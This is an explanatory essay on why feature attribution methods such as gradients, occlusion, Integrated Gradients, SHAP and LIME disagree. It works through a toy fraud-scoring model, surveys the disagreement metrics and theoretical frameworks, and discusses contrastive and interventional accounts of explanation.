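# Disagreement between feature attribution methods: error, or answers to different questions?

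## What an attribution is, and how two of them can disagree

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine learning model by scoring how much each input contributed to it. The inputs, or features, might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of an email or the entries on a loan application. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. "Sneeze" and "headache" get positive scores because they support the prediction, while "no fatigue" gets a negative score because it is evidence against flu.

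Developers use such scores to check what a model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. The accuracy figure alone didn't show which words the classifier relied on, but the attribution for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

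Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods. Two methods applied to the same prediction of the same model often produce different lists, sometimes with different features at the top. One of the lists may be wrong, but both may also be right, because "how much did this feature contribute?" has more than one exact meaning.

### What a method has to fix

A model is a function f that takes d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one number f(x), such as the probability of flu. An attribution is a list of d scores, one per feature, for how much each feature contributed to f(x). This definition doesn't specify what "contributed" means, so each method has to define it.

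Most attribution methods work by comparison. The baseline is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, against which the method compares the prediction, such as a black image or the average customer. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so a method that treats a feature as absent also needs a removal choice, which is whatever it puts in the feature's place, such as zero, a blur or a value drawn from data. The neighbourhood is the set or distribution of altered inputs over which the method summarises the model's behaviour. These three choices, along with the output to explain and what counts as a feature, make up the attribution's specification.

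A feature can be removed in two ways by replacing its value with one drawn from data. Marginal removal draws the replacement without regard to the remaining features, while conditional removal draws one that is consistent with them. For example, when "years of work experience" is removed from a 20-year-old applicant's file, marginal removal may insert 30 years, but conditional removal inserts only values that 20-year-olds have. The two methods are equivalent if the features are statistically independent.

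Many methods also aim for completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regard completeness as a check that the attribution leaves nothing out, which matters most when people use the predicted number itself, such as an insurance premium.

### Six methods

The gradient is the oldest of the common methods for neural networks. It scores a feature by the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the derivative's magnitude to find the pixels that need the least change to affect the score of a class the most. The method compares the input with inputs very close to it and uses no baseline.

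Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. The product is a first-order estimate of how far the output would fall if the feature went to zero, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out, so the method has an implicit baseline of zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) compares this method with the plain gradient on a linear model of an investor's capital in ten years, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums invested in two assets. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which makes the second asset look far more important. For an investor with 100,000 in the first and 1,000 in the second, gradient times input gives (105,000, 10,000), which reverses the order. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures the return on an extra unit of money in each asset, while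 gradient times input measures how much of the total comes from each asset.

Occlusion replaces one feature and records the drop in the model's output, which is f(x) minus f(x with feature i replaced). In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the classifier's output changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" if a ball elsewhere in the picture stayed visible.

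Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

In practice, a computer evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. The scores satisfy completeness, so the method compares the model's output for the whole input with its output for the whole baseline and divides the difference among the features.

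Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The features join one at a time, each receives credit for the change in output when it joins, and the final score is the average over all possible orders of joining. Written over subsets S of the other features, with v(S) for the output when only the features in S are present, the score of feature i is

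φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the name SHAP to a version in which v(S) is the model's expected output given the features in S, which is conditional removal. Their estimators often assume that features are independent, which turns it into marginal removal. Two sets of "SHAP values" for the same prediction can therefore differ because they use different kinds of removal.

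LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, switches off random groups of features, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Altered inputs closer to the original get more weight in the fit, given by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. Han and colleagues proved that several of the other methods also amount to fitting a simple model over some neighbourhood.

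### One prediction, two answers

Take a model with three features that scores bank transactions for fraud:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 0.3·x₃

Features 1 and 2 are warning signs. Having either one adds 1 to the output, and having both adds no more than that. Feature 3 is a weaker sign that adds 0.3. A transaction shows all three, so x = (1, 1, 1) and f(x) = 1.3. The baseline is a transaction with no warning signs, (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0.

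The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change to either feature doesn't change the output, and the gradient is (0, 0, 0.3). Gradient times input gives the same attributions because all the inputs equal 1. Occlusion requires three more runs of the model. Since f(0, 1, 1) = 1.3, removing feature 1 doesn't change the output, and by symmetry neither does removing feature 2. Removing feature 3 gives f(1, 1, 0) = 1.0, a drop of 0.3. Occlusion therefore also gives (0, 0, 0.3).

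Whichever of features 1 and 2 joins first raises the output by 1, and the other adds 0. Each comes before the other in three of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Feature 3 adds 0.3 whenever it joins. Integrated Gradients averages each feature's derivative along the line (α, α, α). For features 1 and 2, the derivative is 1 until α reaches 0.5, where x₁ + x₂ reaches the cap, and 0 after that, so each averages 0.5. Feature 3's derivative is always 0.3.

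| Method | Scores for features 1, 2, 3 | Sum | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.3 | 1 and 2, tied |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.3 | 1 and 2, tied |

The feature at the top of one list is at the bottom of the other, though both lists are calculated correctly. The gradient and occlusion measure how the prediction changes when one feature alone changes. They correctly give features 1 and 2 zero, because a fraudster who hides one of the two main signs still scores 1.3. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide the total of 1.3 among the features, so they can't give both features zero without leaving a full point unassigned.

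Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje drew the term min(x₁ + x₂, 1) as a small network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). They argued that gradients and single-feature removal fail on it because both can underestimate features whose effect has saturated. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the same two zeros are a defect or a correct answer, and much of the later argument repeats this disagreement on larger models.

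The pairs in the table are specific to this function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but occlusion with a zero baseline gives 1. They also show that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ on min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each feature half. They call the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

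A single method can also give attributions that disagree when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, counts such changes as a source of disagreement. In the fraud model, moving the baseline for Integrated Gradients from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), a transaction that already shows the first sign, changes the scores to (0, 0, 0.3), the same scores that occlusion gave. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar case with the product x₁x₂ and conclude that both answers are valid relative to their baselines.

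LIME can produce either list, depending on the neighbourhood width σ. Suppose it uses each of the eight on/off combinations of the three features once, takes the number of features switched off as the squared distance, and applies no penalty for complexity. Features 1 and 2 then each get a coefficient of t/(1 + t), where t = exp(−1/σ²), and feature 3 keeps its 0.3. The coefficient for features 1 and 2 approaches 0.5 in a very wide neighbourhood and 0 in a very narrow one. Feature 3 ranks first when σ is below about 1.09, and features 1 and 2 rank above it when σ is larger, though nothing in the model makes that width special.

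### What plain error looks like

A sham method could score each feature by its own value, such as a pixel by its brightness, without ever evaluating f. For the transaction above, it returns (1, 1, 1). If we replace f with h(x) = 0.3·x₃, which ignores the first two features, the gradient, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all return (0, 0, 0.3). The sham method still returns (1, 1, 1), so its scores can be said to answer a question about the input, such as how bright each pixel is, but not about the model.

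On a photograph with a bright subject, such a map might look convincing, so researchers separate faithfulness, meaning how accurately an attribution reflects what the model does, from whether people find it plausible. The two can be harder to tell apart than the sham method suggests. Gradient times input contains the input as a factor, and Ancona and colleagues remark that it is unclear how much of the sharpness of its maps comes from the original image.

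Researchers often use three tools to detect errors in attributions. A faithfulness metric is a numerical test, usually done by altering the features that an attribution ranks high and measuring how much the output changes. A randomisation test replaces the model's learned weights, or its training labels, with random ones and checks that the attribution changes. The brightness map would fail this test because it would stay the same. Planted ground truth is a feature that experimenters have made a model rely on, so that they know the right answer in advance.

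### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, built the standard measures from interviews with 25 data scientists, 84% of whom had met disagreement in their work. All but one of the interviewees thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, so the measures ignore the size of the scores, except to decide which features rank highest, and look at four things:

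- *Shared top features.* Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k features that two attributions have in common.
- *Order.* Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position. Pairwise rank agreement takes a chosen set of features and gives the fraction of pairs that both attributions put in the same order.
- *Sign.* Sign agreement counts only shared top features that push the prediction in the same direction, and signed rank agreement requires the same position as well.
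- *Rank correlation.* Spearman's coefficient compares two whole rankings and runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones.

In the fraud example, occlusion and Shapley values have a feature agreement of 0 for k = 1 and a rank correlation of −1. For k = 3 their feature agreement is 1, because there are only three features.

The same effect influences some published results. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. One of their datasets, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features, and they report agreement on the top five. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average about 0.71. The fairly high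 feature agreement they found on COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that the methods agree. Rank agreement has no such minimum, and on a news classifier, where the features are words, it was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

How much two methods agree also depends on the unit they score. For photographs, LIME and SHAP scored whole segments of the image, and their rank correlation was about 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

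These figures show how much the methods differ but not why. Krishna and colleagues suspected that error was at least part of the cause. On their tabular data, the methods disagreed about as much for a neural network as for logistic regression, or more, and they suggested that methods may produce "differently false explanations" as models grow more complex. But one pattern in their results looks less like error. On COMPAS, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the gradient disagreed strongly with both gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS and explained most of it by differences in what the methods measure. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive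 the output is to a feature, while the other two measure a feature's contribution relative to a reference value.

### Two models that predict alike

Attributions can also disagree when one method is applied to two models. Suppose that in a bank's records the first two warning signs always occur together, so that x₁ = x₂ in every record. Then g(x) = x₁ + 0.3·x₃ makes the same prediction as f on every record. Occlusion with a zero gives (0, 0, 0.3) for f and (1, 0, 0.3) for g. Both lists are right, because the models differ on inputs such as (0, 1, 1), which the bank has never seen, and occlusion runs the models on those inputs. Shapley values with conditional removal would be identical for f and g, because they depend only on how the models behave on data that occur. They would therefore give feature 2 credit in g, which does not use it.

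Such cases are common. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models across 20 datasets and found that, among pairs that made the same prediction, 76.8% differed on at least one of the top three features. That figure includes pairs that shared two of the three, and only 8.0% of pairs had none in common. The consequences can still be serious. In census data, sex sometimes appeared in the top three for a logistic regression but not for a tree-based model with the same prediction, so a fairness audit would flag one model and not the other. The auditor would not be wrong to use any of the attribution methods, but needs to know which model is in use. When methods disagree about a single model, the question is instead what the scores mean.

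### Four positions

On disagreement of that second sort, between methods, there are four broad positions.

The different-questions view holds that methods that disagree are usually each answering a different question correctly, so a user should pick the specification that fits their question. Sarpong and Commey make the strong claim that when the specifications differ, the disagreement reflects the choice of specification and not the model.

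The hidden-error view holds that some disagreement comes from methods that misreport the model, and that talk of different questions can conceal this.

The limited-information view holds that even correctly computed attributions often fail to tell users what they want to know.

On the consensus view, people should reduce disagreement by combining methods, or by changing the features, regions or model until the methods agree. *GRANITE* (2026), for example, searches for regions of the input space where explanations agree. One such region in the fraud model is where x₁ + x₂ stays below 1. The function is linear there, so occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give the same scores with a zero baseline.

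These positions differ first on whether every method answers a question about the model. Occlusion clearly does, but the brightness map does not. Methods that pass a score backwards through a network by fixed rules fall in between, and Ancona and colleagues observe that the results of these methods are hard to relate directly to any change in the output.

A user's question may also differ from the one a method answers. The Shapley scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) are correct for the fraud model, but with the same input and baseline they are also correct for 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.3·x₃ and for x₁x₂ + 0.3·x₃. Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 0 in the fraud model, by 0.5 in the linear model and by 1 in the model with the product x₁x₂. The scores therefore cannot tell a user what removing a feature would do, even if the software computed them exactly.

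One possible neutral test for settling a dispute between methods is to delete the features that each ranks highest and see which deletion changes the output more. In the fraud example, the result depends on how many features are deleted. Deleting one favours occlusion, because removing its top choice, feature 3, lowers the output by 0.3, while removing either of the features tied at the top of the Shapley list doesn't lower it at all. Deleting two favours Shapley, because removing its top two features lowers the output by 1.0, while removing feature 3 and either of the others lowers it by only 0.3.

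## The formal case that different methods answer different questions

In the fraud example, occlusion did better when one feature was deleted and Shapley values did better when two were, because each list of scores describes the model well on some inputs and badly on others. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, build a general account of disagreement on this idea. They prove that eight common attribution methods all approximate the model f around one input x₀ with a simpler function g. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the approximation's error. Two methods can therefore disagree about a prediction even though each gives the best approximation for its own set of inputs.

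### One objective, eight methods

Han and colleagues call this job local function approximation. A method needs a class G of simple functions, and all eight methods use linear ones. It also needs a random change ξ to the input, which it either adds to x₀ or multiplies with it. The distribution of ξ, written Z, is the neighbourhood. A loss ℓ measures how far g is from f at the altered input, and the explanation is the function with the smallest average loss:

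g\* = arg min over g ∈ G of E_{ξ∼Z} [ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

The weights of the linear function g\* are the attribution scores. Five of the methods look like this, with zero as the removal choice:

| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | The model's gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | Points spread evenly on the line from zero to x₀ | The model's gradient |
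| LIME | x₀ with random features set to zero, with more weight on inputs close to x₀ | The model's output |
| KernelSHAP | x₀ with random features set to zero, with weights that produce Shapley values | The model's output |
| Occlusion | x₀ with one feature set to zero | The drop in the model's output |

SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero, and Integrated Gradients becomes gradient times input as the line shrinks towards x₀. The eighth method, C-LIME, adds the same noise as SmoothGrad but matches the model's outputs instead of its gradients. With enough samples, the two give the same scores.

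LIME and KernelSHAP are regressions by design, so they clearly fit a linear function. Integrated Gradients also fits one, though this is less obvious. Suppose we multiply each feature of x₀ by a number between 0 and 1, using the same number for all of them, so that the altered inputs lie on the line from zero to x₀. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to feature i's multiplier is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, where xᵢ is the feature's value in x₀. This derivative changes along the line, but the corresponding derivative of a linear g is a constant weight, wᵢ. The wᵢ with the smallest average squared error is the mean of xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line, which is the Integrated Gradients formula with a baseline of zero.

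The fraud model, min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 0.3·x₃, shows how two good approximations can disagree. The Shapley scores correspond to the linear function 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.3·x₃. The occlusion scores correspond to 1 + 0.3·x₃, with the constant 1 chosen to match the model's output for the original transaction. The table compares both functions with the model when feature 3 is absent. When feature 3 is present, every number in the table is 0.3 higher.

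| Main warning signs present | Model | Function from occlusion | Function from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The occlusion function is wrong only for transactions with neither sign, and the Shapley function is wrong only for transactions with exactly one. No linear function can be right in all three rows, because going from no signs to one raises the model's output by 1, while going from one to two doesn't raise it. Someone who wants a list of three scores has to decide which transactions the list should describe accurately.

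### The no free lunch theorem

Han and colleagues prove a general version of this limit, which they call a no free lunch theorem after similar results in learning theory and optimisation. Let d(f, G) be the largest error that even the best function in G makes somewhere in the input space X:

d(f, G) = min over g ∈ G of max over x ∈ X of ℓ(f, g, 0, x)

Take any explanation g\* whose loss is at most ε throughout a neighbourhood Z₁. The theorem states that there is always another neighbourhood Z₂ for which

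max over ξ₂ ∼ Z₂ of ℓ(f, g\*, x₀, ξ₂) ≥ d(f, G)

However well an explanation fits the model around x₀ under one definition of "around", there is another definition under which its worst error is at least as large as that of the best simple function. For the fraud model, d(f, G) is 0.25 if we consider only the eight on/off inputs, measure absolute error and allow a constant term. Every list of scores is therefore off by at least 0.25 for some transaction.

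To prove this, let Z₂ be the straight line from x₀ to the input where g\* is furthest from f. The largest loss of g\* on this line is its largest loss anywhere. It can't be smaller than d(f, G), because d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case loss that any function in G achieves.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees only that the explanation fails in some neighbourhood, and the proof chooses that neighbourhood by taking the worst case over the whole input space, which may be an input that nobody cares about. If the features of the fraud model could take any real value, d(f, G) would be infinite, because no linear function stays close to f both for a million warning signs and for minus a million, but that gives a fraud analyst no reason to distrust an attribution.

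The bound also applies to the largest loss in Z₂, whereas the definition of an explanation uses the average loss, so an explanation could fit almost perfectly along the line and go wrong only near its far end. The proof doesn't use Z₁ or ε, so it applies to a list of random numbers as much as to Integrated Gradients. It shows that no linear explanation of a nonlinear model is right everywhere. The different-questions view also needs each method to be right in some neighbourhood, which depends on separate proofs for each of the eight methods. Han and colleagues exclude some popular methods for which they think no such proof is possible, such as guided backpropagation, which alters the rules for passing gradients back through a network.

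How far a user can trust an explanation outside its neighbourhood also depends on what they already know about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model could be any polynomial, its gradient at one input is uninformative about how it classifies other inputs. For any finite set of other points, with any labels, some polynomial has the right gradient and produces those labels. The paper also proves that if the model's gradients are smooth and bounded, the gradient at one input does narrow down what the model can do elsewhere. The worst case in the no free lunch theorem is therefore a bigger concern for a model that may change abruptly than for one known to change gradually.

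The theorem matters in practice in the fraud example, because the occlusion function fails for a transaction with no warning signs. An analyst who wants to know why the model flagged this transaction and not an ordinary one would naturally compare the two.

### Is w or w times x the right answer?

Han and colleagues don't conclude that all eight methods are equally good. If the model is linear, d(f, G) is zero and a single explanation can be right everywhere. They use this case as a "sanity check" for faithfulness, which they call model recovery. When f belongs to G, a method should be able to return f for some neighbourhood of the type it uses.

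For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d with continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights wᵢ and pass. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return the products wᵢxᵢ and fail. In the investor example, the methods that pass return 1.05 and 10, and the methods that fail return 105,000 and 10,000.

The five methods that fail have recovered the model as a function of two switches, z₁ and z₂, which equal 1 when the investor holds the corresponding asset and 0 when the holding is removed. The final capital is exactly 105,000·z₁ + 10,000·z₂, with the products as coefficients. There is still a case for calling the products a failure, because they don't give the model's output for any other investor. For someone with no money in the second asset, they would give it a score of zero whatever its return.

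Han and colleagues trace the failure to the same source, a loss that compares f at the altered input with g at the switches. If the loss compared both functions at the altered input, the methods could recover the weights of a linear model. Integrated Gradients would then no longer multiply by the input and would become the average gradient along the line. For the investor, it would return 1.05 and 10, which don't add up to the 115,000 that the original scores divide between the assets. The changed method therefore answers a different question, and the original is better for an investor who wants to know where the money came from. On this point, the different-questions view is more persuasive than the test that Han and colleagues use to choose between methods.

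The test is still informative, because a method that returned neither the weights nor the products for a linear model would need some other account of what its scores mean. Han and colleagues also give an example where setting features to zero hides a feature's effect. Suppose the model is sin(w·x) and w·x is a multiple of π. The output is then zero whether the feature is present or removed, so occlusion gives it a score of zero, however much the output varies in between. The score correctly measures the effect of removing the feature, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores the feature.

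### What the experiments add

Han and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets. One, from the World Health Organization, has 20 features describing countries between 2000 and 2015, used to predict life expectancy. The other, HELOC, has 24 features describing applications for home equity credit, used to predict whether an applicant would keep up with payments. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, then explained the predictions for 100 randomly chosen test points.

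They first compared each method's scores from a standard software library with the scores from their own matching fit, and the two were very close. The methods also formed two clusters, with SmoothGrad and the gradient in one, and LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input in the other. On linear regression, the smaller cluster's scores matched the model's weights and the larger cluster's scores matched the weights times the input, as the theory predicts.

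They then altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, since a good ranking should put only unimportant features at the bottom. The five methods in the larger cluster did best when the alteration was setting features to zero, but SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when it was adding Gaussian noise. Altering the top-ranked features gave results consistent with these, so which methods did best depended on the type of alteration.

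This is good evidence that the proofs describe the software people use. It is weaker evidence about disagreement on complex models, because the clusters follow the difference between wᵢ and wᵢxᵢ, which exists even for a linear model. Setting a feature of a linear model to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, and adding noise changes it by wᵢ times the noise, so we could predict which methods would do best without running the experiment. The neural networks may also have been close to linear. On the life expectancy data, their squared error on test points was only about 16 to 17% below that of linear regression, and on the credit data they classified 75% of test cases correctly, compared with 74% for logistic regression. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about cases like the fraud model, where the disagreement comes from the way features combine.

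### Changing one choice at a time

An older framework is better suited to those cases. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises the effects of removing many different sets of features. The options for each choice can be combined freely, and Covert et al. did this in their experiments to create more than 60 new methods.

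This scheme is useful because many pairs of methods differ in only one choice. Occlusion and PredDiff both remove one feature and record the change in the prediction, but occlusion replaces the feature with zero, while PredDiff draws a replacement consistent with the other features. SHAP with conditional removal replaces features as PredDiff does but averages over many sets of removed features. If occlusion and this version of SHAP disagree, a user can run PredDiff to see how much of the gap comes from the removal choice and how much from the averaging.

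LIME's regression can reproduce several of these summaries if only its weights are changed. It gives the same scores as occlusion, which removes features one at a time, when only the full input and the inputs missing a single feature have nonzero weight. It gives Shapley values when the weights follow the Shapley formula. Occlusion and Shapley values that remove features in the same way are therefore two settings of one procedure, so it is hard to argue that either is simply broken.

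Like Han and colleagues, Covert and colleagues still rank the options. They argue that only conditional removal follows the rules of probability for the data as they really are, though other researchers dispute this preference. They also argue that blurring part of a photograph doesn't fully remove it, because large, smooth objects such as mountains remain visible. Among the summaries, they prefer Shapley values, partly because removing one feature at a time can give near-zero scores to correlated features that matter a lot together. They add that such drawbacks depend on the use.

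The two frameworks therefore lead to different advice. For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME and advise against KernelSHAP, which estimates the Shapley values that Covert and colleagues prefer. Both sets of recommendations rest on sound mathematics. They differ because Han and colleagues want the explanation to recover the model's weights, while Covert and colleagues want it to divide the prediction among the features.

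### When disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey, in their survey of July 2026, state their claim about differing specifications as a principle: a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a removal choice, a baseline, a path from baseline to input and a distribution of altered inputs. The gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, they point out, so it would be strange if they agreed. They propose a procedure for investigating a disagreement:

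1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their removal choices and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything so far matches.

This principle is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, and applying it would have exposed many of the mismatched comparisons in earlier studies. Taken literally, though, it means we could learn almost nothing from a disagreement. Two methods that match in every choice and have negligible sampling error should give the same numbers, and if they don't, the most likely cause is a software bug.

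Disagreement between methods can also be informative if the user knows how they differ. *GRANITE* proves that when two methods remove features in the same way but treat combinations of features differently, the gap between their scores is a weighted sum of the model's interactions. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. In the fraud model, each main warning sign adds 1 on its own and the two together also add 1, so their interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. Shapley values give each sign half of this interaction, for a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Occlusion gives each sign all of it, for a score of 1 − 1 = 0. The gap of 0.5 is half the size of the interaction, and feature 3, which has no interactions, gets 0.3 from both methods. An analyst who compares the two lists learns that the main signs overlap, which neither list shows alone.

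Methods can also disagree because features are correlated. *GRANITE* gives the example f = 3·x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2·x₄, where x₄ tends to be high when x₃ is high. x₄ doesn't interact with any other feature, but its score still depends on how features are removed. When only x₄ is kept, marginal removal credits it with 2·x₄, while conditional removal adds the expected value of x₃ given x₄.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows when such choices don't matter. Marginal and conditional removal coincide when features are independent, and for a linear model, marginal removal is the same as replacing each absent feature with its average. A user who can establish either condition can rule out one source of disagreement without deciding which removal choice is better.

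### From a question to a neighbourhood

None of this work includes a method for turning a user's own question into a specification. Han and colleagues base their advice mainly on the type of data. For continuous features, they recommend methods that add noise, or repaired versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input; for on/off features, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. For other discrete features, they advise designing a new method. Within each type, the user has to find the neighbourhood "most suitable in the given context".

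The features in the fraud example are on/off, so this advice rules out the gradient. It still allows both occlusion and KernelSHAP, which rank feature 3 at opposite ends, so it doesn't settle the disagreement the analyst started with.

Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that earlier ways of sorting methods don't explain how to choose an appropriate one. In their framework, users decide how strongly the scores should reflect dependence between features and how much of each interaction to credit to a feature. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind an attribution, which lets a reader see what an analyst chose but not whether it suited the analyst's purpose. Someone who asks whether the bank would still have flagged the transaction without the first warning sign can reasonably pick occlusion, since the question is about removing one feature. An analyst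 answering "Why did the model flag this transaction?" has to choose the removal, baseline and neighbourhood, because the question doesn't specify any of them.

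## What counts as an explanatory question

Everyday why-questions, like the fraud analyst's, often leave the comparison open. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, writes that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen was probably the first to emphasize this point, in 1980, and illustrates it with the question of why Adam ate the apple. If we want to know why Adam ate it and not someone else, a good answer is that nobody else was there. If we want to know why he ate the apple and not the pie, a good answer is that he is watching his diet. Both answers can be true, since they address different comparisons.

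Peter Lipton, another philosopher, put such questions in the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P happened and Q, the foil, did not. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, illustrate his view with a beetle species that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle lived at that temperature and had both mutations, Lipton would explain its long wings by the temperature, because the beetle would still have grown them with only one of the mutations. Kumar and colleagues see a conflict with Shapley values, which divide the credit among the temperature and both mutations.

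The conflict mostly disappears once we choose the foil. Let the output be 1 for long wings and 0 for normal ones, and calculate Shapley values with three different beetles as the baseline:

| Baseline beetle | Temperature | Mutation 1 | Mutation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mutations, wrong temperature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No mutations, right temperature | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No mutations, wrong temperature | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

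The baseline supplies the Q in "Why P rather than Q?" Lipton's answer is in the first row, and a breeder who keeps every beetle at the same temperature would want the answer in the second row.

When the baseline is the average prediction, E(f(x)), Kumar and colleagues read Shapley values as answers to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" They object that the model may not output that average for any input, so the foil may be a case that nobody would expect. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, ask users to choose the foil deliberately. For example, to explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, not with every essay.

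They tested this on a model of loan defaults that gave a rejected high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28. When the applicant was compared with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When the applicant was compared only with accepted applications, their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts ranked first in both comparisons. An applicant who saw only the first set of attributions would think that income had played no part in the rejection.

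Naming a foil doesn't settle every disagreement, because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can share a baseline and still divide the credit differently, as they did for min(x₁, x₂). The choice of foil can also leave out what most needs explaining. Räz points out that someone who has received a bad decision may want to know why the organisation used this model rather than another, which no comparison between inputs to the same model can answer.

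### Explanation as intervention

The philosopher James Woodward's theory adds a demand that an explanation correctly describe what would happen if someone intervened. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, applies it to models through the case of Jack, a patient without symptoms whom an algorithm diagnoses with a rare disease. If lowering the heart rate in Jack's file, and changing nothing else, removes the diagnosis, then his heart rate is a cause of the prediction. Watson gives Woodward's three conditions for a causal explanation of why the output is y for the input x:

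1. The explanation's general claims are at least approximately accurate, and so are the reported input and output.
2. According to the explanation, setting the input to x produces y.
3. Some possible intervention would set the input to a different x′, and the explanation correctly describes the different output that would follow.

To apply these conditions to the fraud model, we read each list of scores as a prediction of how far the output falls when we remove features. The Shapley list (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) correctly predicts a fall of 1.3 if we remove all three, and the occlusion list (0, 0, 0.3) correctly predicts a fall of 0.3 if we remove only feature 3. The sham method that scores features by their own values returned (1, 1, 1). That list is wrong for all seven combinations of features we could remove, so the method fails the third condition.

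Each of the other two lists is right about some interventions and wrong about others, as we would expect from the no free lunch theorem. Woodward's conditions therefore rule out the sham, but the user can't use them to rank the other two without first saying which interventions matter.

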